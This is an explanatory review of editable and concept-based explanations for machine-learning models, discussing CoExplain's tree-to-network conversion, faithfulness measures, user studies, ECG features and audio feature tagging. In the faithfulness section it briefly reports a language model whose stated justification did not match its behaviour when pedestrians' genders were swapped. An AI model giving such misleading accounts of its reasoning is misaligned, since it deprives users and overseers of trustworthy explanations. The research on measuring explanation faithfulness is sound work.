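# Concept-based explanations and feature extraction for explaining multimodal models

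## What an editable explanation is, and what images and sound add to the problem

An editable explanation describes how a machine-learning model makes decisions, and when a person edits the description, the model changes to match. For example, if the explanation of a bank's loan model includes the rule "approve if the applicant is over 40 and has missed no payments", a loan officer who thinks 40 is the wrong age can change it to 30 or remove the condition without any training in machine learning. A model that sorts photographs takes pixels as inputs, so a rule about its inputs would concern something like the brightness of pixel 31,207. That pixel may fall on a bird's wing in one photograph and on a patch of sky in the next, so nobody can correct the rule by saying how bright it should be. Sound poses the same problem, because one second of speech, recorded at a common rate, is a list of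 16,000 air-pressure readings, none of which means anything alone.

A US lender that turns down a loan application must send the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the law as requiring that those reasons reflect the real basis of the model's decision. But the notice is read-only, so someone who finds a reason mistaken can complain about it, but the model stays the same. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), proposed explanations that people can edit. They built CoExplain, where people edit a decision tree and a neural network changes with it. They tested it on tables of incomes, house prices and heart-disease patients, whose columns are things people already reason about, such as age, living area and resting blood pressure.

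According to the paper, the method "does not directly extend to perception tasks (e.g., vision, audio)" because table columns suit slow, deliberate reasoning, whereas seeing and hearing depend on innate processes or well-practised skills. Most people can tell a sparrow from a pigeon but would struggle to write down the rule they use. The paper suggests "feature extraction and concept-based explanations" as a workaround, but apart from one preliminary demonstration on heart recordings, it leaves that work to others.

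### The basic terms

In this field, an explanation is anything that represents a model's behaviour in a form people can read, such as a rule, a tree, a list of weights or a coloured picture. It is about how the model works, which may differ from how the world works. A *post-hoc explanation* describes an already trained model without changing it. A model is *interpretable by construction* when what people read is also what computes the answer, as with a small decision tree.

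Researchers have long disagreed about whether to explain a model after it is trained or build a readable one from the start. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly accurate one would equal the model and make the original redundant. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, give the usual reply that models built to be readable often perform worse, because readability limits what they can compute. Rudin denies this for tables with meaningful columns, where simple and complex models tend to score about the same. For images, Rudin grants that deep networks brought large gains and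 that interpretability is much harder to define.

Editing a rule in a model that is interpretable by construction changes the model itself, whereas editing a post-hoc explanation changes only a description of the model until someone applies the edit to the model.

A *concept* is a property that a person can name and recognise, such as "striped" or "whispered". Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define it mathematically as a function c: X → [0, 1], which gives every possible input a score from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with values in between for degrees of presence. Other authors let the score be any real number, which makes little difference.

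The word "feature" can mean two different things. A *measured feature* is a number that a fixed, known procedure computes from the signal. In the heart demonstration by Chen and colleagues, standard software measured the length of the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat on an electrocardiogram, and the decision tree used that duration as it would use a patient's age. A *learned feature* is a direction or unit in a trained network's activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. Learned features come without names, so *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) ran an automatic labelling tool over the sets of 8,192 or 16,384 that it extracted from image classifiers. The best of the tool's top three suggestions was "balls" for a feature the paper describes as "ball", "rugby" for one it describes as a person with a shirt, and "flexible" for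 limbs. A name on a learned feature is therefore a guess that somebody needs to check.

A *multimodal model* takes more than one kind of input at once. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, work with one that uses a news article's abstract and accompanying photograph to assign the article to a section of the newspaper. They found few earlier attempts of this sort, because most concept research deals with images alone.

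### Why a heatmap leaves nothing to edit

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier is the heatmap, or saliency map, a copy of the picture coloured according to how much each pixel contributed to the answer. Some methods find these contributions by covering or altering parts of the input and observing how the output changes, while others calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. The heatmap shows which pixels mattered but not what the model recognised in them. As *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey of explainable AI in computer vision, points out, a highlighted spot on a bird's head could mean that the model has learned "bird beak" or merely "bright area".

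Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph for which the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a similar problem when a network mistook a picture of basketball for volleyball. The heatmaps for the two answers did not reveal why, but scores for individual concepts showed that the ball, the jerseys and the players' limbs all counted towards both sports.

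Heatmaps do not help people much either. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe an experiment using pictures with captions printed at the bottom, such as a cab above the word "cab". One model classified by the object and another by the caption, and 50 people had to work out which was which. With heatmaps, 52% got it right, which is about chance. With concept scores, nearly everyone did, though the task was easier with these scores because they directly addressed the alternatives in the question. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked participants to predict a network's answers for new images. Those with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, more often than those without them but still not often. A systematic review, *How explainable AI affects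 human performance* (2024), is more favorable, judging heatmaps valuable for detecting bias, but it finds no convincing evidence that they help with simple image classification.

Even if a heatmap were perfectly accurate, it would be hard to edit in a general way. A person could mark a region and tell the developers that the model should ignore it, and researchers have used heatmaps to guide training in roughly this way. But the mark applies to only one picture. It can't express a rule such as "ignore the grass whenever there is a cow", because a heatmap doesn't identify objects or state conditions.

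### A concept layer and an editing layer

The proposed solution is to split the model in two. The *concept layer* turns an image or a recording into scores for concepts or features, and the *editing layer* turns those scores into a decision, using rules, a tree or a set of weights that a person can change. The model is then f(x) = g(h(x)), where h produces the scores from the input x and g decides from the scores alone. Chen and colleagues sketch the same approach of inferring the concepts first, then treating them as the columns of a table and editing as before.

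The concept layer might turn a photograph of a bird into "yellow belly 0.9, black crown 0.2, hooked beak 0.1". The editing layer could then hold a rule such as "if yellow belly is above 0.5 and black crown is below 0.5, the bird is species A". An ornithologist who knows that the females of species A have pale bellies can see that the rule excludes them and fix it. The editing layer could also hold risk formulas like 0.3 × age + 0.5 × blood pressure, which Chen and colleagues mention as another form in which experts keep their knowledge, and a person can change a weight as easily as a threshold.

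Concept bottleneck models, covered in a later section, are built this way, with every prediction passing through a layer of named scores. Other methods fit a concept layer to a network that has already been trained. Many of them reconstruct the network's activations from the concept scores, then explain the prediction made from the reconstruction. Kůr and colleagues warn that this prediction may differ from the original one.

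The split between scores and rules also moves the difficulty into the scores. Choosing a threshold for "yellow belly" is now easy, but the score itself usually comes from a neural network as opaque as the one the scheme was meant to explain. The rules are also limited to the concepts that have scores. If no score records the shape of the tail, an expert who knows that the tail is what matters can't write a rule about it.

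### Three questions under the word "faithfulness"

Whether any of this works depends on tests, and researchers describe several different tests with one word.

Faithfulness usually refers to whether the explanation matches the model. Kumar and Ahuja define this precisely using a *surrogate*, a simple function that tries to reproduce the model's output from the explanation alone. Write φ(X) for the model's output on input X, E(X) for the explanation, s for the surrogate and d for a measure of distance. The error is the sum of d(φ(X), s(E(X))) over all inputs, and an explanation is completely faithful when the surrogate reproduces the output every time. However, an explanation can match a model's outputs without citing the features the model uses. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both in the data, an explanation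 that cites race could still match the model's outputs fairly well. Anyone who deleted race from that explanation would be removing a feature the model never used.

Tests of faithfulness can disagree. Suppose a loan model rejects anyone who has high debt or missed payments, an applicant has both, and the explanation names only the missed payments. If we keep the missed payments and hide the debt, the model still rejects the applicant, so the explanation passes a test called sufficiency. If we hide the missed payments instead, the model still rejects the applicant because of the debt, so the explanation fails a test called comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that requiring faithfulness alone leaves choices open, and that these have to be made according to the explanation's purpose.

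Other authors use *faithfulness* to mean that a concept's score matches its name. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) call a concept layer faithful when its scores come as close as possible to the true presence of each concept in the actual task's images. They note that their definition differs from related ones. Moreau and colleagues begin with the first meaning, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. They then also require that the model detect its concepts accurately and that the scores carry no information beyond what the concepts' names mean (such extra information is known as leakage). Their definition therefore covers both whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning and whether scores match their labels. *Concept accuracy* is a clearer name for the match between score and label.

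Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation "should help an observer predict how the model will behave" on similar inputs. The older name for this property is *simulatability*. If a language model diagnoses heart disease in one patient and not in another who differs only in age, its explanation should mention age. They tested 18 language models that explained their own answers, with other language models as the observers. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors, but they could also be badly misleading. GPT-5.2 justified letting a car drive straight on by a principle of not taking active measures, then chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Simulatability connects to the two-layer scheme because, as Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) remark in *Interpreto*, a person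 who can predict the concept scores from the input, and the output from the scores, can simulate the whole model.

An imaginary bird classifier shows that faithfulness, concept accuracy and an observer's ability to predict the model's answers can each be high when another is low. The classifier answers "goldfinch" whenever its "yellow belly" score passes 0.5, but the score actually responds to garden feeders, which appeared in most of the goldfinch photographs in its training data. The explanation is faithful because the model computes exactly this rule, but its concept accuracy is very low. An observer who believes the label will wrongly predict the model's answer for a goldfinch in a field. If the same classifier were instead explained with a separate score that tracked yellow bellies perfectly, concept accuracy would be perfect but the explanation would not be faithful. An observer who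 sees only goldfinches at feeders can predict the classifier's answers by recognising the bird, whatever explanation is shown.

Real systems fail in similar ways. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept layer with random mixtures of a network's activations, and the classifiers built on top still reached competitive accuracy. The mixtures preserve enough of the original information for the final stage to recover it, so the model can decide entirely through "concepts" that have no meaning.

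The prediction test has a loophole too, because an explanation can score well by revealing what the classes are. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a text classifier's answers using different explanations. They hid the class names behind labels like "Class 1" so that the models couldn't simply solve the task themselves. They then added a dummy explanation that listed the true class names as its concepts, such as "surgeon" for the class of surgeons. It scored higher than every genuine concept method in the comparison, even though it contains no information about how the classifier works.

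## Turning written rules into a working model

CoExplain, built by Chen and colleagues, is an editing layer that works with table columns, so it needs no concept layer beneath it. Its three functions translate between the user's decision tree and the neural network that makes the predictions. Read makes a tree from a network, Write makes a network from a tree, and Enhance retrains the network on data and shows the user the resulting tree.

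The design came from interviews in which Chen and colleagues watched 14 university students write rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred rules that made sense to them over a supplied rule that scored better. One explained that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". But the students had trouble choosing cutoffs, since someone can know that high blood pressure is a bad sign without knowing where "high" begins. They also found it tedious to improve a tree by trial and error, and one abandoned the original rules after four rounds.

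### From a network to a tree, and back

To explain a network, Read runs data through it, records its outputs and fits a decision tree to them. Because the tree is fitted to these outputs rather than the true labels, it describes the network, including its mistakes, rather than the data. This technique, called distillation, works on any model because it needs only inputs and outputs, but the resulting tree is an approximation. CART, the standard algorithm for fitting the tree, adds one test at a time, choosing the one that best separates the classes at that point. Chen and colleagues then adjusted the tree's depth to maximize its agreement with the network.

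Write needs no data, because it copies the structure of the tree into the wiring of a network. Take a tree with two tests. If x₁ is at least 5, the answer is class I. Otherwise the tree tests x₂, and the answer is class I if x₂ is at least 8 and class II if it is not. Write builds the matching network in three layers:

1. Each test gets a pair of neurons, one that outputs 1 for "yes" and one that outputs 1 for "no". For the first test they compute step(x₁ − 5) and step(5 − x₁), where step(z) is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. The threshold sits in the neuron's bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs.
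2. The second layer joins the tests along each path with AND. For two values p and q it computes max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1.
3. The output layer joins the paths that lead to the same class with OR, by adding their values and clipping the sum at 1.

Call the yes and no neurons of the first test a and b, and those of the second test c and d. The whole network is then:

class I = min(1, a + max(0, b + c − 1))

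class II = max(0, b + d − 1)

The path from x₁ ≥ 5 straight to class I has only one test, so its value passes through the second layer unchanged. Write can also add spare neurons with weights of zero, which do nothing at first but let later training add tests.

### A worked case

Suppose x₁ is 4 and x₂ is 10. The first test fails and the second succeeds, so a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 0. Class I gets min(1, 0 + 1) = 1 and class II gets 0, as in the tree.

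However, a network made of step functions can't learn. Training adjusts each number according to how a slight change in it would affect the error, but moving a threshold from 5 to 5.01 changes almost none of the answers. CoExplain therefore replaces the step with the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at z = 0. The table compares the two versions for this input and for a second, (4.5, 7.5), which is close to both thresholds.

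| | (4, 10), step | (4, 10), sigmoid | (4.5, 7.5), step | (4.5, 7.5), sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: x₁ ≥ 5 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.38 |
| b: x₁ < 5 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.62 |
| c: x₂ ≥ 8 | 1 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.38 |
| d: x₂ < 8 | 0 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Class I | 1 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Class II | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |

For (4, 10), the smooth network still picks class I, with a score of 0.88 instead of 1. For (4.5, 7.5), it wrongly picks class I. Both values are below their thresholds, so the tree picks class II, but the first test's "yes" neuron still contributes 0.38 to class I, which is enough for class I to win. For this tree, the network misclassifies an input equally far below both thresholds unless that distance exceeds about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2).

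How much this matters depends on the units. Few patients have a blood pressure within 0.69 of a threshold, but when a yes-or-no column such as marital status is stored as 0 or 1 with the threshold at 0.5, everyone is exactly 0.5 away from it. Unless the software rescales its inputs, the correct neuron for that test initially outputs 0.62 for every person.

Chen and colleagues state that Write can "exactly convert" a tree into a network. That is true of the version with steps, but not of the smooth version that CoExplain trains. *Neural Random Forests* (2016) also turned trees into networks with smooth curves in place of steps, but presented the result only as a "warm start", a better place to begin training than random weights. *Model family selection for classification using Neural Decision Trees* (2020) describes a variant with a parameter that sets how steep the curve is. Making the sigmoid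 ten times steeper would fix the second input above, giving class II a score of 0.99 and class I 0.01. It would also slow learning, because training relies on the slope of the curve to move the threshold, and one unit away from a threshold that slope would drop from about 0.2 to 0.0005.

A network can match a tree by giving the same class once a cut-off turns its score into a decision, or by giving a score close to the tree's own 0 or 1. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies both for networks with a single hidden layer, using a measure of how geometrically complex a function is. Kumar constructs a smooth score of finite complexity that, at a fixed cut-off, exactly recovers a box-shaped region like those trees produce. The tree's own jump from 0 to 1 has infinite complexity by the same measure, and so does the version that smooths each test with a sigmoid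 once the tree has two levels. CoExplain's networks have more layers, so the theorems don't cover them, but the distinction still applies. A network can give the same class as a tree in nearly every case while its scores, which a user might read as confidence, differ considerably from the tree's.

### Letting data improve the user's tree

Enhance has a mild and a strong version. The mild version retrains only the biases in the first layer, so the tree keeps its shape and a threshold of 5 might become 5.5. A user can lock a threshold, which freezes the two biases that hold it. The strong version retrains every weight, including the spare ones, so tests can move, disappear, or appear on columns the user never mentioned. CoExplain then distils a new tree from the retrained network and displays it beside the user's own, and the user can accept all or part of it.

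Training on data alone could wipe out what the user wrote. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, therefore has three parts:

L = L_data + λ_b · L_behaviour + λ_t · L_topology

L_data measures the network's errors against the true labels. L_behaviour measures how much the new tree's answers differ from those of the user's tree. L_topology is based on the tree edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Users set the two λ values with sliders. In the study, one participant turned structural similarity down to the minimum to give the AI more freedom, and another turned both sliders up to make it keep a favoured attribute.

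CoExplain calculates the edit distance by counting edits outside the network, so the distance provides no gradient for training. Chen and colleagues therefore use a second model to estimate it from the network's weights. As printed, L_topology is the squared error of that estimate, so it would be zero whenever the estimate is accurate, even if the distance is very large. Presumably the software penalises the distance itself, since otherwise the slider for structural similarity would do little.

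One participant's editing history shows how a user and Enhance can take turns improving a tree. The participant's first tree for predicting incomes was 66.0% accurate, and four edits by Enhance raised this to 71.8%. The participant accepted the edits and then made further changes, which lowered accuracy to 68.6%. Two more rounds of Enhance raised it to 73.8%, and the participant stopped there.

### The user study

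Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain on 43 people aged 19 to 30, recruited through a university mailing list. Fifteen could only read the AI's tree (the Read-only group), 14 could edit a tree by hand (Editable), and 14 could also use Enhance (CoExplain). Everyone worked on all three datasets, each with four or five columns and two possible answers, such as high or low income.

To make people and AI disagree, the researchers split each dataset in two, using gender for the income and heart disease data and an age of 50 for the housing data. They trained a network on one part and derived a "guideline rule" from the other. Participants received this rule as background knowledge and as a starting point for editing. They then saw 20 cases per dataset and predicted the AI's answer to each, first with its tree hidden and then with the tree in view. The table gives the percentage they got right.

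| Dataset | Read-only, hidden / shown | Editable, hidden / shown | CoExplain, hidden / shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6 / 77.1 | 80.6 / 87.5 | 81.4 / 91.9 |
| House price | 61.6 / 61.9 | 82.5 / 89.6 | 80.6 / 87.6 |
| Heart disease | 60.5 / 74.4 | 89.2 / 92.8 | 84.4 / 93.9 |

People who could edit did much better than people who could only read, and the two editing groups did not differ significantly. Chen and colleagues credit the *generation effect*, a finding from psychology that people remember what they produce better than what they are shown. But readers had to predict a network trained on unfamiliar data, while editors had to predict a model that started from their own rules. One editor said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The researchers could have separated the effect of writing the rules from the effect of predicting a different model by showing each reader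 a tree that an editor had written and having both predict the same model.

The paper describes random assignment to groups, but the Editable group appears to be the same 14 students who took part in the interviews. The Editable participants and the interviewees are both labelled E1 to E14, and Chen and colleagues report analysing the interviewees' predictions with the main results. If they are the same students, comparisons with the Editable group are weaker than those between Read-only and CoExplain.

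The remaining results show what editing gained and what it cost.

| | Read-only | Editable | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the network's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits separating the AI's tree from the guideline rule | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Editing operations | – | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Rounds of editing | – | 3.62 | 1.59 |
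| Editing time in minutes | – | 7.18 | 3.36 |

Editing by hand lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points on the data the network originally learned from, and Enhance recovered about half of that. On the guideline data, the editors' models scored much higher, although the effect varied by dataset and the overall difference between conditions was not statistically significant. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on which data resemble the cases the model will be used on. Chen and colleagues treat the guideline data as the user's target. In their appendix, though, they liken it to partial textbook knowledge and the original data to the real world. By that comparison, the editors made the model less accurate on real cases.

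The tree distances are less impressive than they look, because editors started with the guideline rule and could have scored close to zero by leaving it unchanged. The savings in effort are more convincing. With Enhance, people spent 53% less time editing and still produced more accurate models on both datasets. They accepted about 90% of the suggested edits, which could mean that the suggestions were good or that people deferred to them. One participant expected the AI to "just give me a better one", and another went along with it to see what would happen after it kept removing their age attribute.

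The distilled trees agreed with their networks on about 97% of cases. Agreement varied little across the study, and the variation had no clear effect on how well people edited. The 97% figure compares each network with the tree distilled from it, not with the tree the user originally wrote, so it doesn't cover the errors in the worked case above. With agreement this high, Rudin's argument for readable models would favor deploying the tree and discarding the network, which would change about 3 answers in 100. The main reason to keep the network here is that gradient descent can adjust it, which is how Enhance works.

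### Writing rules compared with labelling examples

The usual way to correct a model is to train it on more labelled examples. Chen and colleagues compared this with rule editing on the heart-disease data, using a simulated labeller that followed the guideline tree in every case. The fine-tuned network needed 148 labels, about 32% of the 460 cases, to match the average performance of CoExplain's users. Labelling those cases would take 16.28 minutes at 6.6 seconds per label, a rate taken from earlier research, while users spent 3.36 minutes editing.

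However, the task suited rules unusually well. Participants had to teach a small decision tree that they were given at the start, so they only had to keep or adapt it. A person labelling examples has to convey the same tree one case at a time. The result would probably differ for a task like telling a sparrow from a pigeon, where labelling examples is easier than writing rules. The simulation does favour labelling in one way, by assuming that the labeller never makes a mistake.

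### Who edits, and what happens when they are wrong

The participants were mostly students with no special knowledge of house prices or heart disease. In *RuleEdit*, Lee and Teo tested rule editing on people with more relevant experience. Nine therapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation and 12 less experienced health workers and students judged videos of patients raising a hand to the mouth. Participants could change the thresholds of simple rules about the movement and relabel cases they disagreed with. The system averaged the rules' outputs with those of a neural network whose weights stayed fixed.

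When participants could preview how an edit would change both the model's accuracy and its grouping of cases, their feedback improved performance on the patient concerned by 36.38%, compared with 11.50% when they could preview accuracy alone. But when Lee and Teo applied the feedback across patients, the edits made with both previews left performance 5.05% below the starting point. The therapists' edits showed the same pattern, so expertise didn't prevent it. This matters for CoExplain because its tree applies to everybody, so a user who changes a threshold to fix one case also changes the answer for anyone else whose value falls between the old threshold and the new one.

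Enhance offers some protection against a mistaken rule because the data can correct a bad threshold. But a user who is confident in the mistake can remove that protection by locking the threshold or raising the similarity sliders. Users' approval of rule editing doesn't protect against mistaken rules either. Nine of the 14 people who tried an image-labelling tool in *HEPHA* (2025) endorsed its rule editing, but one of them warned that rules with high accuracy could be overgeneralised, wrongly placing many images in a class.

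Rules can also come from a language model. Chen and colleagues asked one to improve a decision tree for predicting income. The suggested tree lowered the education threshold from 13 to 12 and made similar small changes elsewhere. It also tested a column called "hours-per-week", which the original tree called "working-hours". A parser could catch the mismatched column name, but not a threshold that is plausible but wrong.

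Size is another limit. The researchers kept trees to four levels so that participants could follow them. A full four-level tree has 15 tests and needs 30 neurons per layer, so the networks had about 150 neurons in five layers. A full ten-level tree has 1,023 tests and needs 20,460 neurons. That is still a small network by current standards, but nobody could check 1,023 tests by reading them. Chen and colleagues suggest breaking large models into modules that people edit separately. Their heartbeat demonstration, which linked nine trees, was a step towards this, but they did not test it with users.

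### A tree or a list of weights

An editing layer could also be a list of weights, where each attribute adds to or subtracts from a total. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built an editor called GAM Changer for a flexible version of this, the generalised additive model:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here y is the prediction, g is a fixed function that converts it to a suitable scale, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that gives one attribute's contribution at each of its values. Users can drag or smooth the curves. Since the curves are the model, an edit takes effect exactly as drawn, with no conversion into a network. Changing one curve doesn't affect the others.

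A physician on the team used the tool to edit a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, trained on records of 26,564 patients. The model's temperature curve showed a peak in risk at about 96°F, higher than at 95°F. There is no physiological reason for this peak, so the physician smoothed it away. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, which the team suspected reflected doctors waiting to see whether fever medicine worked. The physician flattened the dip in case it made sick children look healthier than they were. Wang and colleagues added safeguards that would also suit a tree editor. The tool recomputes accuracy after each edit, for everyone or for a chosen subgroup, and warns about side effects, for example that an edit aimed at elderly patients will mostly affect women. It also keeps a history so that users can undo changes.

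In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared how well people understand decision trees and lists of weights. (Lim also worked on CoExplain.) They showed 340 people a tree, a list of weights or a mixture of both to explain a network that classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Participants predicted the network's answers, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. They then tried to change the network's answer by altering one attribute.

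With trees, people's accuracy on mushrooms fell from 78.7% with the tree in view to 63.9% from memory, and on wine from 74.8% to 63.9%. With weights, seeing the explanation made no significant difference. In interviews for the same project, people often ignored the exact weights and remembered only the direction of an effect, such as which way more alcohol pushed the answer. A tree, however, is of little use to someone who forgets which test comes next. Neither format was better overall. Trees led to higher accuracy on mushrooms when people could see the explanation (78.7% against 65.6%), perhaps because the mushroom attributes interact more, and weights led to higher accuracy on wine from memory (72.3% against 63.9%).

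Participants found it harder to change the network's answer than to predict it. On wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees, while on mushrooms the formats did not differ significantly. Participants changed the input, not the model, but editing a rule requires similar backward reasoning from a desired answer to the change that would produce it. The trees scored low partly because they agreed with the network on only 90% of cases, so a person could move a value just past a tree's threshold without changing the network's answer. Rawshan and colleagues had also excluded 300 other people who failed a simple comprehension check beforehand, so nearly half of those who signed up had trouble reading the explanations.

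The choice also depends on what the user needs to express. A tree can hold a condition such as "a pale belly is fine if the bird is female", which a plain list of weights can't, though some additive models include terms for pairs of attributes. Weights are better for evidence that accumulates, because a tree can only approximate a formula like 0.3 × age + 0.5 × blood pressure with a long series of threshold tests. Weights are also less sensitive to noise. If a concept layer scores "yellow belly" at 0.49 in one photograph and 0.51 in a nearly identical one, a rule with its threshold at 0.5 sends them down different branches, while a weighted sum barely changes.

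## Measuring features directly from a signal

The simplest way to get columns for an editing layer is to measure them directly from an image or a recording. For example, a program can find where a heartbeat wave starts and ends, or count how often a sound wave crosses zero, and enter the result in a table. This requires no trained network, and anyone who can read the program can check how it works.

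### Heartbeats

An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity. Each beat begins with a small bump, the P wave, as the electrical signal spreads through the upper chambers. The QRS complex follows as the signal spreads through the lower chambers. The PR interval is the time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. Traditional ECG machines apply rules to such measurements. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives the example of a machine that diagnoses first-degree heart block whenever the PR interval is longer than 200 milliseconds. A cardiologist could easily edit that rule.

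Chen and colleagues built their heartbeat demonstration on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ten-second recordings from 18,885 patients. They used the free software package NeuroKit2 to measure the durations and heights of the waves, the heart rate and its variability. The rules came from the nine steps in a textbook, *Rapid ECG Interpretation*. Each step became a decision tree, which CoExplain turned into a small network and trained on the recordings while keeping it close to the textbook's rule. Where one step depends on another, its network takes the earlier network's output as an input. One tree tests durations such as QRS and PR, and its possible diagnoses include bundle branch block and Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, two faults in how the signal travels through the heart.

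The nine linked networks predicted 21 diagnoses with an accuracy of 92.02%. This figure may overstate their performance, because most patients don't have most diagnoses. If each diagnosis applied to 8% of patients, a program that always predicted "no" would also be right 92% of the time. The reported AUROC of 0.836 is more informative. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with a diagnosis above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

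The paper used the textbook in place of a human editor and included no user study, so we don't know whether cardiologists would find the trees easy to edit or whether their edits would improve the diagnoses.

Some of the features are yes-or-no answers with built-in thresholds, which users can't change by editing the tree. "Bradycardia" means a heart rate below 60, and "old age" means over 30. These thresholds are set in the measuring program, so a user who thinks 30 is far too young would have to replace the "old age" test with one on the patient's actual age, which is also on the list of features.

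### What audio software measures

Sound has its own standard measurements. Software usually cuts a recording into short frames, computes each measurement for every frame and then averages over the clip. The common ones are:

- Energy, usually as the root mean square (RMS): square the air-pressure readings, average them and take the square root. Louder recordings have higher values.
- Zero-crossing rate, which is how often the wave changes sign. A pure tone of 100 hertz (Hz) does so 200 times a second, while a hiss does so thousands of times.
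- Tempo, an estimate of the beats per minute.
- Spectral centroid, the average frequency in the sound, with stronger frequencies counting for more.
- Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a handful of numbers that describe the overall shape of the spectrum, meaning how the energy is spread from low frequencies to high ones.

If m(f) is the strength of the sound at frequency f, the spectral centroid is:

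centroid = Σ f · m(f) / Σ m(f)

A sound with strength 3 at 200 Hz and strength 1 at 1,000 Hz has a centroid of (600 + 1,000) / 4 = 400 Hz. Raising the higher tone to strength 3 moves the centroid to 600 Hz, and most listeners would call the result brighter.

To compute MFCCs, software groups the frequencies into bands that are narrow at the low end and wide at the high end, roughly as human hearing does. It takes the logarithm of the energy in each band and summarises the resulting curve as a set of coefficients. The first few describe the curve's broad slope, and later ones describe its finer ripples. The coefficients help a classifier tell an "ah" from an "ee" sung on the same note. But nobody can hear "MFCC 7", so writing a rule about it is about as hard as writing one about a pixel, even though it is exactly defined.

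### Turning a clip into words

Even the spectral centroid is hard to interpret, since few people know whether 1,900 Hz is high. In *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, Das and Hitzler (2026) translated such numbers into words. They computed 57 features for each three-second clip in a set covering five musical genres and five instruments. Eight of the features have a pair of tags, such as "soft" and "loud" for energy, "dark" and "bright" for the centroid, and "pure" and "rich" for bandwidth, which is how widely the energy spreads around the centroid. A clip gets the low tag if its value is at or below the 25th percentile of the training clips, the high tag if it is at or above the 75th, and no tag in between.

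Here is how this would work for one clip of quiet piano music, with invented numbers.

| Measurement | This clip | 25th percentile | 75th percentile | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (RMS) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.18 | soft |
| Spectral centroid | 1,900 Hz | 1,600 Hz | 2,900 Hz | none |
| Spectral bandwidth | 1,500 Hz | 1,800 Hz | 2,600 Hz | pure |
| Tempo | 92 | 103 | 136 | slow |

The clip is now labelled "soft, pure, slow". Suppose a neuron in a music classifier responds strongly to this clip and to others like it. Nearly all of them are soft and pure, but some are slow and some fast. Many of the clips that barely activate the neuron are soft or pure but not both. The expression that best separates the two groups is therefore "pure and soft". Das and Hitzler obtained this expression for two of their neurons.

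An editing layer could use the same words in a rule such as "if pure and soft, then classical". CoExplain could accept the numerical version, "if RMS is at most 0.07 and bandwidth is at most 1,800 Hz, then classical", without changes. Das and Hitzler aimed instead to describe an existing network.

### Describing neurons with tags

Their network takes the 57 features as input instead of the sound. It passes them through layers of 256, 128 and 32 neurons to predict the genre or instrument. It was right 94% of the time on genres and 81% on instruments. The genre figure may be too high if clips from the same song were in both the training and test data.

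Das and Hitzler studied the 32 neurons in the last of these layers. For each neuron, they found its highest activation on the test clips. They used clips that reached at least 60% of that maximum as positive examples and clips at 20% or less as negative ones, and left out the rest. A program called DL-Learner then searched for the combination of tags, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that covered the positive examples and excluded the negative ones.

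Such a search always returns something, so they checked each expression on other recordings. The recordings for the genres came from a different music collection. They considered an expression confirmed if at least half of the clips that fitted it drove the neuron to at least 60% of its maximum. They then used a standard statistical test on a separate set of recordings to compare clips that fitted the expression with clips that didn't.

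| | Genres | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 32 | 32 |
| Neurons that never activated | – | 4 |
| Confirmed expressions | 9 | 10 |
| Confirmed and statistically significant | 7 | 9 |

About a quarter of the neurons had a description that passed both checks. Das and Hitzler cite similar studies of image networks in which the shares were 30% and 45%.

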